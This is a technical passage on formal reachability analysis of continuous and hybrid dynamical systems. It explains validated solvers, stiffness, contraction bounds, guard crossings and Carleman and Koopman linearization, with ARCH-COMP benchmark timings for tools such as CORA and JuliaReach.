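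The same idea works for periodic orbits. In *A database of rigorous and high-precision periodic orbits of the Lorenz model*, Barrio, Dena and Tucker computed starting points to 1,000 digits and proved that each orbit exists, using intervals of size 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An orbit that returns exactly to its starting point repeats forever, so following it for one period is enough.

A computer-assisted proof is only as reliable as its program, and Tucker had found and fixed bugs in his. In *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, Immler (2018) repeated the computation with a solver he had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. He confirmed the trapping region, the cones and the stretching bounds. His computation took 132 hours of processor time, compared with 30 for Tucker's program on a different modern machine.

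An earlier version of Immler's solver needed about 7,000 hours for the trapping region alone, and the new version takes about 3 hours. Most of the speedup came from splitting the sets less and intersecting them with fewer intermediate planes. Two parts of the proof are still not formally verified. Immler assumes Tucker's bounds for the cube around the origin, and he does not formalise the final argument that uses the numerical results to prove that a chaotic attractor exists.

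### Stiffness

Stiffness can make a system hard to verify even when its trajectories converge. A system is stiff if some of its motions die out much faster than the changes of interest but still force an ordinary step-by-step solver to take very short steps. Take y′ = −1000y, and let h be the step length. The explicit Euler method multiplies y by 1 − 1000h at each step. If h exceeds 0.002, this factor is below −1, so the computed solution grows without bound although the true one quickly decays towards zero. The implicit Euler method divides y by 1 + 1000h, so the computed solution never grows, however long the step. Ordinary solvers for stiff systems therefore use implicit methods, which let them choose steps to suit the slow motion.

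ARCH-COMP tests stiffness with the Robertson reaction, which has three chemical concentrations as its variables:

x′ = −0.4x + βyz
y′ = 0.4x − βyz − γy²
z′ = γy²

The competition sets (β, γ) to (100, 10³), (1,000, 10⁵) and (1,000, 10⁷). Early in the reaction, y settles near √(0.4/γ), and small deviations decay at a rate of about 2√(0.4γ), which is 40, 400 and 4,000 per unit of time in the three settings. The time horizon is 40 units.

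The tools must enclose x + y + z at the end to within a width of 10⁻⁵. The three equations add up to zero, so this sum never changes, and the starting state is known exactly. The true width is therefore zero, and any width in the result is error that the method added. Geretti and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Tool | Seconds, γ = 10³ | Seconds, γ = 10⁵ | Seconds, γ = 10⁷ | Steps, γ = 10³ | Steps, γ = 10⁷ | Final width, γ = 10⁷ |
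|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 111 | 450 | 594 | 10,000 | 123,675 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CORA | 151 | 239 | 310 | 16,501 | 25,960 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DynIbex | 831 | 5,589 | 6,432 | 13,949 | 147,066 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| JuliaReach | 25 | 92 | 217 | 33,430 | 320,181 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

(KeYmaera X proved symbolically in 0.2 seconds that the sum is constant, which covers all three settings but does not enclose the individual concentrations.)

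DynIbex took almost two hours for the stiffest setting, even though the problem has only three variables and no initial uncertainty. JuliaReach took the most steps in every setting but was still the fastest. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, it took 3,810 seconds for the stiffest setting with only 71,117 steps. Its average step became almost 80 times faster within a year, after its developers reworked their libraries and changed some settings.

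### Why large implicit steps do not carry over

DynIbex used an implicit method on this benchmark, and its steps still averaged only 0.0003 in the stiffest setting. An implicit method keeps the computed values stable, but a validated solver must also prove a bound on their error. That error depends on the solution's derivatives during the step, so the solver usually begins by finding a box that contains the solution throughout the step.

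A common way to confirm such a box is an inclusion test like the one Tucker describes. The solver guesses a box B around the current set X, and checks that X plus the step length times the range of rates over B still lies inside B. For y′ = −1000y, let X be the interval from −w to w and B the interval from −r to r. Rates in B can be as large as 1000r, so the test requires

w + 1000hr ≤ r

For any positive w, this is impossible once h reaches 0.001, however large r is. This step limit is half that of the explicit Euler method. The Picard check in Taylor-model tools limits the step in a similar way. Both tests depend on the size of the slope of the dynamics, so a decay rate of 1,000 restricts the step as much as a growth rate of 1,000.

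In the stiffest Robertson setting, the fast decay rate falls from about 4,000 to about 1,000 as the reaction proceeds. A test of this kind would limit steps to about 0.00025 at first and about 0.001 later. JuliaReach, DynIbex and Ariadne used average steps between 0.0001 and 0.0003, which is consistent with that limit, although the accuracy target also shortens steps. CORA's steps were longer, averaging 0.0015, probably because its linearization methods advance the linear part of the dynamics with a matrix exponential, which reproduces fast decay at any step length.

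Even if the solver had a suitable box, a large step would give a large error bound. The error of a fourth-order method involves the fifth derivative of the solution, which for y′ = −1000y has size 1000⁵|y|. An ordinary solver estimates the error near its computed solution, where the fast motion has died out and y is almost zero. A validated solver must allow for every y in the box, so its error bound for one step of length h is proportional to (1000h)⁵ times the size of the box. With h = 0.01, (1000h)⁵ is 100,000, which the small constant in the error formula only partly offsets.

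### Contracting systems

A long horizon need not be expensive if the system itself removes errors. A system is contracting if the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially. In the form that *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, gives, the bound is

|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ ke^(−ct)|x₁(0) − x₂(0)|

where c is the contraction rate and k is a constant. To find c, a tool can compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates, and take the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. This number, the logarithmic norm of J, also appeared in the error bound for Krylov methods. If it is at most −c at every state, the bound holds with k = 1. If it is not negative everywhere, measuring distance with a different metric may still reveal contraction.

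The logarithmic norm distinguishes decay from growth. It is −1000 for y′ = −1000y, so the width of a set shrinks by a factor of e^(1000h) over a step of any length h. A global contraction bound can therefore avoid the inclusion test that slows the analysis of stiff systems.

Disturbances prevent the set from shrinking to a point. Suppose that they can push a trajectory away from the undisturbed one at a rate of at most b. *Tie-Line Scheduling Using Real-Time Contraction Metrics* (2026), which concerns power grids, derives a bound of this form for the radius r of the reachable set around the undisturbed trajectory:

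r(t) ≤ r(0)e^(−ct) + (b/c)(1 − e^(−ct))

In the long run, the radius is at most b/c. With c = 0.5 and b = 0.01, a set of radius 1 shrinks to a radius of about 0.027 after 10 time units, and the bound then stays just above 0.02 over any longer horizon.

The errors a method introduces behave the same way if it carries them forward without repeated wrapping. The table shows the total error when each step of length 0.01 adds an error of 10⁻⁶ and the dynamics then shrink, preserve or stretch all earlier errors.

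| Effect of the dynamics on errors | Horizon 10 | Horizon 100 | Horizon 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink at rate 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Preserve | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Stretch at rate 0.5 | 0.03 | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹³ |

Contraction is a strong requirement that chaotic systems cannot satisfy. A van der Pol oscillator cannot satisfy it either, because trajectories starting at different points on its cycle never converge. The Robertson reaction also fails. Its fast motions decay, but x + y + z is constant along each trajectory, so trajectories with different values of this sum never converge.

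### Recent work with contraction bounds

Several recent methods use contraction bounds without requiring the whole system to contract all the time. The ConReach algorithm, from *Geometric Reachability for Attitude Control Systems via Contraction Theory* (2025), follows a known trajectory of a rotating body and surrounds it with a ball of radius r. For each time step, it encloses the possible motions in a rough tube, bounds the relevant matrices there, and searches for the lowest rate a at which it can find a suitable metric. It then multiplies r by e^(aτ), where τ is the step length. The rate can be positive in some steps and negative in others, so later contraction can offset earlier growth. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) also builds reachable sets from norms.

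Balls are a poor fit when variables behave very differently. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) therefore separates oscillating from non-oscillating motions in linear power-system models. It encloses the non-oscillating motions in boxes, which work well because these motions do not rotate. It uses contraction to enclose the oscillating motions in norm balls, which avoid the wrapping effect because rotation does not change the shape of a round ball.

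For systems with random disturbances, the corresponding result is a tube that contains the whole trajectory with a stated probability. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) bounds the tube's radius using a time-varying contraction rate, and allows for periods when trajectories may diverge from the plan.

In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025), the original bound was too loose for contracting systems over long horizons because of how it was proved. The remedy is to divide the horizon into short intervals, bound the deviation within each one, and add up the probabilities of failure. If the total allowed probability of failure is 1%, split equally among 100 intervals, each interval may fail with a probability of at most 0.01%.

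## What does switching between modes add?

A flowpipe follows one differential equation. When the system switches modes, the tool must compute which states can switch, where the reset puts them, and how to continue from there. This can make a system with four variables harder to verify than one with fifty.

### One switch, step by step

Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition*, describe the standard procedure:

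1. Compute the flowpipe for the current mode and find the segments that touch the guard.
2. Intersect each of those segments with the guard, because only the states in the intersection can switch.
3. Apply the reset to each resulting piece.
4. Drop any piece that lies inside a set already explored in the same mode, because it leads to nothing new.
5. Start a new flowpipe from each remaining piece, or merge the pieces and start one flowpipe from the merged set.

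In the thermostat example, the rooms reach 18 °C at times between 1.05 and 1.54 hours. With steps of 0.01 hours, 50 segments touch the guard, so one switch can produce 50 new flowpipes. Shorter steps make the flowpipe tighter but produce more pieces. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) points out that this happens even when the flow heads straight at a single guard. Merging the pieces does no harm in the thermostat example, because every room switches at exactly 18 °C with its timer reset to 0, so the pieces differ only in when they start.

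The intersection in step 2 often takes a lot of computation, because zonotopes and support functions are poorly suited to it. An exact intersection usually requires converting the set to a list of inequalities, and a zonotope with 50 generators in five dimensions can need 460,600 inequalities. Tools therefore approximate the intersection. In several 2026 benchmarks, CORA projects the last zonotope before the guard onto the guard and uses the main directions of the projection to enclose the crossing.

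The work shrinks if the guard involves only a few variables. Bogomolov and colleagues compute the flowpipe in those variables alone until it touches the guard, and compute the other variables only for the segments that touch. Their largest test, an oscillator with a chain of filters, had 1,027 variables, but only three appeared in the switching conditions and the safety property. The method verified it in 509 seconds, with at most five switches. SpaceEx needed 8,700 seconds for a version with 259 variables and ran out of time on one with 515. The advantage disappeared on a 131-variable version modified so that about 120 variables appeared in the switching conditions.

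### Merging or branching

If every switch leaves b pieces and the tool follows each one separately, k switches produce bᵏ branches. With 20 pieces per switch, there are 400 branches after two switches and 3.2 million after five. Merging all the pieces after each switch keeps the number at one but adds states that no trajectory reaches.

*Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions* (Forets, Freire and Schilling, 2020) gives an example that shows where these states come from. A variable x starts at 10, decays according to x′ = −x, and doubles about once per unit of time. Suppose the first doubling can happen at any time between 0.9 and 1.1. Whenever it happens, x is 20e^(−1.1) ≈ 6.66 at time 1.1, because x decays at the same proportional rate before and after doubling.

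A tool that merges all the pieces no longer tracks which value of x goes with which doubling time. Just after doubling, x lies between 6.66 and 8.13, and up to 0.2 units of time may remain until time 1.1. The merged set therefore includes the lowest value paired with an early doubling, and its range at time 1.1 is 5.45 to 8.13. After a second doubling, between times 1.9 and 2.1, the range at time 2.1 is 3.28 to 7.31, although the only true value is 4.90. Cutting the first window into 20 pieces keeps every branch within about 1% of the true value at time 1.1, but each branch then splits into 20 more at the next doubling.

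As a compromise, tools can merge neighbouring pieces into a few groups. Over-approximation can still create extra branches, because the computed set may touch a guard that no real trajectory reaches. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) notes that a tool may then explore whole subtrees of switches that never occur in the model.

Hybrid zonotopes instead store all the pieces in one object. They add binary factors to a constrained zonotope, and each combination of binary values selects one piece, so 20 binary factors can describe about a million pieces. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) extends them to discrete-time nonlinear systems. The representation still grows with the number of steps, as *pyspect* (2025) notes. Finding a variable's maximum generally requires searching over the binary combinations.

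### A spacecraft that may abort at any time

The spacecraft rendezvous benchmark has only four continuous variables, two for position and two for velocity. The craft approaches a target, changes to a second controller within 100 metres, and may abort. After an abort it drifts without control and must miss the target. In the linear version, eight scenarios vary the time of the abort. Althoff and colleagues report these times, in seconds, for 2026:

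| Time of abort, in minutes | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| Between 120 and 125 | 17.5 | 1.2 |
| Between 120 and 145 | 27.4 | 1.8 |
| 240 | 39.1 | 108 |
| Between 235 and 240 | 67.3 | No result |
| Between 230 and 240 | 71.5 | No result |
| Between 50 and 150 | 120 | No result |
| Between 0 and 240 | 239 | No result |

CORA took six times as long when the abort could happen at any time up to 240 minutes as when it happened at exactly 240 minutes. When a guard permits a switch without forcing it, CORA avoids branching by uniting all the segments that touch the guard before intersecting them with it.

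JuliaReach handled a 25-minute window starting at 120 minutes but failed on a five-minute window starting at 235 minutes, so the window's length does not fully explain the difficulty. A preliminary analysis indicated that aborting is safe only up to about 250 minutes, so late aborts probably leave less room for over-approximation. JuliaReach also encloses its sets in boxes here, which discards the relation between position and velocity. That relation matters because a drifting craft's velocity determines where it goes.

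In the nonlinear version, the abort can happen at any time between 120 and 150 minutes. CORA verified this version in 37 seconds, JuliaReach in 61 and DynIbex in 141, but Ariadne did not finish. Geretti and colleagues attribute this to the abort guard, which produced an extremely large number of trajectories that Ariadne has no strategy for recombining. They describe the crossing region itself as geometrically very simple. The failure is therefore little evidence of how well Ariadne handles the nonlinear equations.

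### Collisions and near misses

In the gearbox benchmark, a small difference in the starting state can change the sequence of switches. Two gears move towards each other until their teeth mesh. From some starting positions they mesh without colliding, and from others the teeth collide several times first. The state set can also intersect several guards at once. The task is to show that the gears mesh within 0.2 seconds and that the total impulse from the collisions stays below a limit.

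CORA and JuliaReach each took between 2 and 3.2 seconds, but for a very small set of starting positions. The original problem lets the gear start anywhere across the width of the gear spline, whereas the competition uses intervals between 0.1 and 0.3 mm wide (assuming the model uses metres). Althoff and colleagues suggest covering the full width by splitting it and combining the results. The benchmark shows that the tools can handle collisions, but not how long the original problem would take.

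A guard that the flow barely touches causes a different problem. The Lotka-Volterra benchmark models a population of prey x and predators y:

x′ = 3x − 3xy
y′ = xy − y

The populations cycle around the point (1, 1), and the guard is a circle of radius 0.161 around that point. Trajectories start at y = 1 with x between 1.288 and 1.312. They all cross the lower part of the circle, but near the top some pass just inside it and others just outside, so some cross the circle twice in one cycle and others four times. The tools must find both cases and enclose all final states in a box with an area below 0.01.

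| Tool | Seconds | Area of the final box |
|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 81 | 0.00025 |
| CORA | 9.6 | 0.0089 |
| DynIbex | 21 | 0.00065 |
| JuliaReach | 1.6 | 0.00009 |

CORA's box is about 100 times as large as JuliaReach's and only just meets the limit. However, the equations are the same inside and outside the circle, and crossing it resets nothing, so a tool can compute one flowpipe and check afterwards which sets touch the circle, as JuliaReach essentially does. If crossing changed the dynamics, trajectories that crossed would move apart from those that just missed, and the tool would have to follow both groups.

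(KeYmaera X proved an invariant of the populations but did not count the crossings.)

### Fifty-one variables, or a thousand switches

The powertrain benchmark shows that switching can be easy to handle even with many variables. It models an engine connected to a chain of rotating masses, and its largest version has 51 continuous variables. A small gap between two parts gives it three modes: contact on the left, no contact, and contact on the right. When the vehicle changes from full braking to full acceleration, the parts must cross the gap once and not return.

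With the largest starting set, JuliaReach verified the 51-variable version in 0.009 seconds, while CORA took 227 seconds. Part of the difference comes from CORA's smaller time steps, which were 0.0001 seconds compared with 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for JuliaReach. The starting states form a line segment, and every trajectory passes through the same modes in the same order. Bogomolov and colleagues report that the switching conditions involve only one variable.

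The brake benchmark has four state variables and a clock. Its controller measures the brake's position every 0.0001 seconds and updates two of the variables, so it makes 1,001 jumps in 0.1 seconds. If each jump split the set of reachable states in two, following every piece would produce about 2 × 10³⁰¹ branches. JuliaReach, using the method of Forets and colleagues, takes 0.10 seconds to run.

The method separates the clock from the other variables. Since the guard depends only on the clock, the tool can calculate in advance which time steps allow a jump, and never has to intersect a set with a guard. If there is no uncertainty in the timing, exactly one set jumps each time, so b is 1 in the formula bᵏ and the number of branches stays at 1 for any k.

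The original brake model also has uncertain physical parameters. For one uncertain parameter and exact controller timing, Forets and colleagues report a run time of about 9 seconds, compared with about 48,100 seconds in earlier work with Flow*. The earlier work treated the parameter as an extra state variable and did not exploit the linear dynamics. It also modelled the controller's timing differently, so the two runs solved slightly different problems.

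Adding a timing error of up to a ten-millionth of a second (jitter) raises JuliaReach's time in the competition only to 0.17 seconds, because it merges the few sets that can jump. But the result becomes less precise. In the tests by Forets and colleagues, the table gives the final width of the computed range for the brake's position, in metres:

| Time step, in seconds | Exact timing | With jitter |
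|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00074 | 0.0029 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000073 | 0.00095 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000073 | 0.00089 |

With exact timing, a tenfold shorter step narrows the range tenfold, but with jitter, the last reduction in step length hardly helps. Some of the remaining width is real, because jitter spreads the states, and some comes from merging them 1,001 times. The results do not show how much each contributes.

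### Replacing switches with an uncertain system

In one version of the platoon benchmark, the three vehicles can lose and regain radio contact at any moment. The guards are always open, so the system can switch any number of times within a second, which makes it impractical to branch or merge at each switch. CORA and JuliaReach use continuization, which replaces the hybrid automaton with a continuous system that has uncertain parameters.

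Let A₁ be the matrix of the system with radio contact and A₂ the matrix without it. At every moment the true system uses one of the two, so its matrix always has the form

A(t) = λ(t)A₁ + (1 − λ(t))A₂, with 0 ≤ λ(t) ≤ 1

Here λ is 1 with contact and 0 without it. The same blending works for the matrices for the leading vehicle's acceleration. If the tool lets λ vary arbitrarily between 0 and 1, the new system has no guards and includes every trajectory of the automaton, so a safety proof for the new system also covers the automaton.

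The new system also allows intermediate values such as λ = 0.5, which the automaton never uses. If the automaton can switch arbitrarily, this adds almost no new behaviour, because switching very quickly and spending half the time in each mode produces nearly the same motion. If it switches only occasionally or at known times, continuization can add many behaviours that the automaton cannot produce.

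It also makes each step harder, because the tool must multiply an uncertain matrix by an uncertain state. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this without enclosing the result in a convex set. With one uncertain parameter, each multiplication turns a polynomial zonotope with h generators into one with 2h + 1, so the tool has to reduce the number of generators repeatedly.

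When contact could be lost at any time over 20 seconds, CORA proved the looser of two distance requirements in 7.8 seconds and the stricter one in 25 seconds. JuliaReach took 22 and 180 seconds, respectively. CORA needed a zonotope order of 800 for the stricter requirement. When contact changed exactly every five seconds, CORA proved the stricter requirement in 3.1 seconds with order 20, and JuliaReach took 0.05 seconds.

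### What predicts difficulty

The number of modes alone is a poor guide to how hard a system is to check. Bu and colleagues report that BACH checked a clock-synchronisation protocol with 4,194,304 modes, up to 30 switches deep, in 0.10 seconds. On a cruise controller with five variables and 32 modes, SAT-Reach got only three switches deep in 275 seconds and XSpeed only two, while BACH reached 30 in 0.33 seconds. BACH is built for piecewise constant dynamics, whereas the other two use more general methods. The developers ran the tools on their own machines.

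A better guide is the number of flowpipe segments that can switch at each guard, which depends on how long the set touches the guard and how short the time steps are. It is two or three for the brake with jitter, and 6,000 for a spacecraft that can abort at any time in 240 minutes, with JuliaReach's usual step of 0.04 minutes. The number of switches matters greatly when each one leaves several pieces or adds merging error, but much less when the timing is exact.

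The guard's geometry determines how much precision the tool loses at each crossing. A flat guard in one variable that all trajectories cross quickly, as in the powertrain, causes little trouble even with 51 variables. Intersecting the reachable set with a guard that involves many variables takes a lot of computation. If trajectories only graze the guard, neighbouring states can go through different sequences of modes.

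## Can nonlinear dynamics be replaced by simpler dynamics?

Tools can verify linear systems with far more variables than nonlinear ones, so one approach is to replace a nonlinear system with a linear one. A proof about the replacement also covers the original if the tool bounds the difference between the two and adds that bound to the reachable sets it computes. Conservative linearization and hybridization use linear systems that are each accurate only in a small region of the state space. Koopman and Carleman methods add variables in search of a single linear system that is accurate everywhere.

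### Conservative linearization

Near any chosen point x\*, Taylor's theorem lets us write a nonlinear system x′ = f(x) as

x′ = f(x\*) + A(x − x\*) + L, with Lᵢ = ½(x − x\*)ᵀJᵢ(ξ)(x − x\*)

Here A is the Jacobian of f at x\*, and Jᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th rate. The formula is exact, but ξ is an unknown point between x\* and x, so the remainder L is also unknown. In *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss bound L over a set of states and treat it as a disturbance that can take any value within the bounds. The linear system with this disturbance can then reproduce every trajectory of the nonlinear one. At the next step, the method picks a new x\* near the centre of the new set.

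There is a circular dependence here. The bound on L must hold at every state the system visits during the step, but those states depend in turn on L. The method resolves this by assuming a limit and checking it:

1. Compute the reachable set for the step with L = 0.
2. Enlarge this set by an allowance, which is the step length times a growth rate that the user chooses for each variable.
3. Compute the largest disturbance that cannot push a state beyond the allowance.
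4. Bound L over the enlarged set. If L stays within the limit from step 3, accept the result. Otherwise, split the starting set in two and repeat the step for each half.

This is sound because no trajectory can leave the enlarged set during the step. Until it left, a trajectory would be inside the set, where L is within the limit, and a disturbance within the limit cannot push it out.

In the earlier example x′ = x², with starting values between 0.9 and 1.1 and a step of 0.1, the method linearizes around 1.05, its estimate of the set's centre halfway through the step. This gives x′ = 2.1x − 1.1025 + L, with L = (x − 1.05)². Without L, the values during the step range from 0.9 to 1.234. If the user allows a growth rate of 0.05, the enlarged set runs from 0.895 to 1.239, and L is at most 0.0359 on it. The check succeeds because this is below 0.0449, the largest L that keeps growth within the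 allowed rate. The computed set at the end of the step is 0.984 to 1.238, and the true one is 0.989 to 1.236. With an allowed growth rate of 0.03, L could reach 0.0351 but the limit falls to 0.0270, so the method splits the starting set into two halves, which both pass.

How well the method scales depends mainly on how often it has to split sets. Althoff and colleagues tested it on a chain of water tanks, where the only nonlinear terms are square roots of single water levels. With exactly known parameters, the computation took 18 seconds for 6 tanks, 65 for 12 and 704 for 30. On the same computer, a van der Pol oscillator with just two variables took 76 seconds, longer than the 12-tank system, because it needed more time steps and repeated splitting.

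*Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* replaces the linear approximation with a polynomial one because splitting reachable sets makes the number of linearizations grow exponentially. If the polynomial keeps the second-order terms, the remainder is third-order and shrinks faster as the reachable set narrows. But the reachable sets are then no longer convex, so each step takes more computation.

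In the 2026 competition, according to Geretti and colleagues, CORA linearized the Laub-Loomis model for the two smaller initial sets but needed polynomials for the largest. It also needed polynomials for the coupled van der Pol oscillators. Linearization was enough for the traffic and Lotka-Volterra benchmarks, which both start from narrow sets.

### Hybridization

Hybridization prepares the local linear systems in advance. It divides the state space into cells and gives each cell its own linear system, with a disturbance that covers the linearization error anywhere in the cell. The result is a hybrid automaton with one mode per cell and guards at the boundaries between cells. Asarin, Dang and Girard studied this approach in 2003 with a fixed partition of the state space.

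The number of cells follows from the remainder formula. Let every cell have width h along each axis, with x\* at its centre. No coordinate of x − x\* can then exceed h/2, so

|Lᵢ| ≤ Kh²/8

where K is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the entries of Jᵢ. To keep the error below ε, the cells can be at most √(8ε/K) wide. If the region of interest has width W along each of n axes, covering it takes about

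(W√(K/(8ε)))ⁿ cells

For an equation whose only nonlinear term is x², K is 2. With W = 2 and ε = 0.01, the cells are 0.2 wide, so there are 10 per axis and 10ⁿ in total. Grids for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grow at the same rate.

Only the ranges of variables that appear in nonlinear terms need to be divided into cells. Five of the seven variables in the Laub-Loomis model appear in such terms, so 10 cells per axis would give 100,000 cells instead of 10 million.

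An older variant bounds the rates in each cell only by constants, which turns the system into a rectangular automaton. This simplifies the dynamics further but needs much smaller cells, because the error shrinks in proportion to h instead of h². Near x = 1, x² changes by about 2h across a cell, so keeping that change within 0.01 takes cells of width 0.005, or 400 per axis instead of 10.

A narrow flowpipe passes through very few of these cells. A straight line through a grid with n variables and w cells per axis crosses at most n(w − 1) internal boundaries, so with 10 variables and 10 cells per axis it passes through at most 91 of the 10 billion cells. A tool can therefore build each cell only when the flowpipe reaches it. Conservative linearization uses the enlarged set itself as the cell. This set moves with the flowpipe, so there are no boundaries to cross and no intersections with guards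 to compute.

Neither version avoids the exponential growth when sets are wide. A box wider than a cell along every axis overlaps at least 2ⁿ cells, and the tool must follow the flow in each. With conservative linearization, the tool must instead split wide sets repeatedly, which causes the same growth.

### An exact lifting

Both of these methods need a new linear system every time the set moves to a new region. Lifting avoids this by adding variables, each a function of the original ones, until the dynamics become linear. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Koopman Invariant Subspaces and Finite Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, give an example in which this works exactly:

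x₁′ = μx₁
x₂′ = λ(x₂ − x₁²)

The only nonlinear term is x₁², so we add the variable y = x₁². By the chain rule, y′ = 2x₁x₁′ = 2μx₁² = 2μy. The system becomes

x₁′ = μx₁
x₂′ = λx₂ − λy
y′ = 2μy

These three equations are linear and reproduce every trajectory of the original system exactly, as long as y starts at x₁². That condition moves the nonlinearity into the starting set. If x₁ starts between −1 and 1, the valid pairs (x₁, y) again form an arc of a parabola, so any convex set that contains them also contains pairs with y ≠ x₁². The tool may have to split the starting set, but it doesn't have to split again at later steps because the dynamics are linear.

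The example needs only one extra variable because x₁ has a linear equation of its own. For x′ = x², each new variable requires another, since the derivative of x² is 2x³, the derivative of x³ is 3x⁴, and so on. No finite set of variables that includes x gives a linear system. Solutions of a finite linear system exist for all time, but the solution of x′ = x² that starts at 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

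Chaos rules out a finite lifting too. Trajectories on the Lorenz attractor stay bounded but move apart exponentially, which cannot happen in a finite linear system. Brunton and colleagues also argue that a system with several fixed points has no finite lifting that includes the state, because a finite linear system has only one fixed point.

Exact liftings sometimes exist when the lifted variables do not include the state. For x′ = x² with positive x, the function g = e^(−1/x) satisfies g′ = g, and x can be recovered as −1/ln g. But finding g amounts to solving the equation, and Brunton and colleagues note that for most systems such functions remain hard both to find and to invert.

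### Carleman linearization

Carleman linearization truncates the infinite lifting of a polynomial system. Every polynomial system can be rewritten in the quadratic form x′ = F₁x + F₂(x ⊗ x), sometimes with extra variables. Here x ⊗ x lists all products of two state variables. The method adds every product of up to N variables as a new variable. The derivative of a product of k variables contains products of k and k + 1 variables, so the equations for products of N variables include products of N + 1 variables. The method drops these higher-order products, which leaves a finite linear system.

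For n state variables, the lifted system has

n + n² + … + nᴺ

variables. With n = 10 and N = 4, that is 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110. This count treats x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ as different, and merging such duplicates leaves 1,000. With 100 state variables, there are 101 million, or 4.6 million after merging.

Methods for large linear systems can handle some of these sizes. CORA's largest linear result in 2026 had 125,000 variables, and a system with 39 state variables, lifted to order 4 with duplicates merged, would fit within that. The lifted matrix is also sparse if each original equation has few terms. Only the first n variables need bounds, so *Reachability of weakly nonlinear systems using Carleman linearization* (Forets and Schilling, 2021) uses support functions in 2n directions, whatever the order N.

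The harder problem is bounding the effect of the terms that the method drops. Forets and Schilling take a bound from earlier work on quantum algorithms:

error ≤ ‖x₀‖Rᴺ(1 − e^(Re(λ₁)t))ᴺ, with R = ‖x₀‖‖F₂‖/|Re(λ₁)|

λ₁ is the eigenvalue of F₁ with the largest real part. The bound has two conditions. The real part of λ₁ must be negative, so that the linear part of the dynamics pulls every state towards zero, and R must be below 1, so that this pull outweighs the nonlinear terms. The bound then holds for all time and shrinks exponentially as N grows.

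Forets and Schilling illustrate the method with the equation x′ = −0.5x + 0.625x², starting at x = 0.5, for which R = 0.625. Because this equation has an explicit solution, we can compare the bound with the true error. At order 4, the bound is 0.0018 after 1 unit of time and the true error is 0.0015. After 10 units, the bound is 0.074 but the true error is 0.0013. The bound doesn't account for the solution's decay towards zero.

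Their epidemic model has three variables and meets both conditions, with R ≈ 0.68. At order 5, the lifted system has 363 variables, and the analysis took 0.185 seconds, compared with 6.14 seconds for a Taylor-model method. However, the states are numbers of people in a population of 10 million, so ‖x₀‖ is about 7 million. The formula therefore gives an error bound of roughly 45,000 people after four days and about a million in the long run. Forets and Schilling had to recompute the bound by hand at day 4, from the smaller set the system had reached by then.

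The other model, a discretised equation for fluid flow on ten mesh points, has R ≈ 18.6. The computed sets still looked accurate, but the bound does not apply, so the sets cannot be used to prove anything about the original system. High dimension makes the condition on R harder to meet. If every variable starts at 0.1, ‖x₀‖ is 0.2 for four variables and 1 for a hundred, so with the same F₂ and λ₁, R is five times as large for the hundred-variable system.

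Other bounds do not require this kind of stability but hold only for a short time. *Explicit Error Bounds for Carleman Linearization* (Forets and Pouly, 2017) gives two. *Beyond Carleman Linearization of Nonlinear Dynamical System* (2025) proves one for equations in a single variable, and finds that the approximation is more accurate when the starting value is close to zero. *New convergence results for Carleman linearization* (Boreale and Collodi, 2026) gives the newest bounds, working with the original polynomial instead of first making it quadratic. It assumes that zero is a fixed point and that a bound on the trajectory's size is already known, for example from a rough flowpipe.

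They test their bound on two systems with two variables each, a van der Pol oscillator and the Stuart-Landau system, whose linear part is contracting. The table gives the guaranteed error in one variable with a budget of 150 monomials, next to the bound from Forets and Pouly that uses the same kind of information about the trajectory:

| Time | Van der Pol, 2026 bound | Van der Pol, 2017 bound | Stuart-Landau, 2026 bound | Stuart-Landau, 2017 bound |
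|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

The new bounds are much tighter, but they guarantee convergence only up to times of about 0.56 and 0.69, almost the same as before. A full cycle of this van der Pol oscillator takes between 6 and 7 time units. For the Stuart-Landau system, the limit depends on the starting state. Under Boreale and Collodi's condition for convergence over unlimited time, starting at 0.2 instead of 0.5 would remove the limit.

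A tool can get past a short time limit by restarting. It computes a set for a short step, adds the error bound, and lifts the enlarged set again for the next step. The matrix stays the same, which is an advantage over conservative linearization. But each restart must enclose the products of the state variables again, which brings back the errors of repeated enclosure.

### Fitting a Koopman model to data

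Carleman linearization uses products of state variables and needs the differential equations. Koopman methods allow any functions of the state, called observables, and can work from data alone. The Koopman operator takes an observable g and returns a function whose value at each state is the value g will have one step later. It is linear even if the dynamics are not, because the later value of a sum of two observables is the sum of their later values. However, it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

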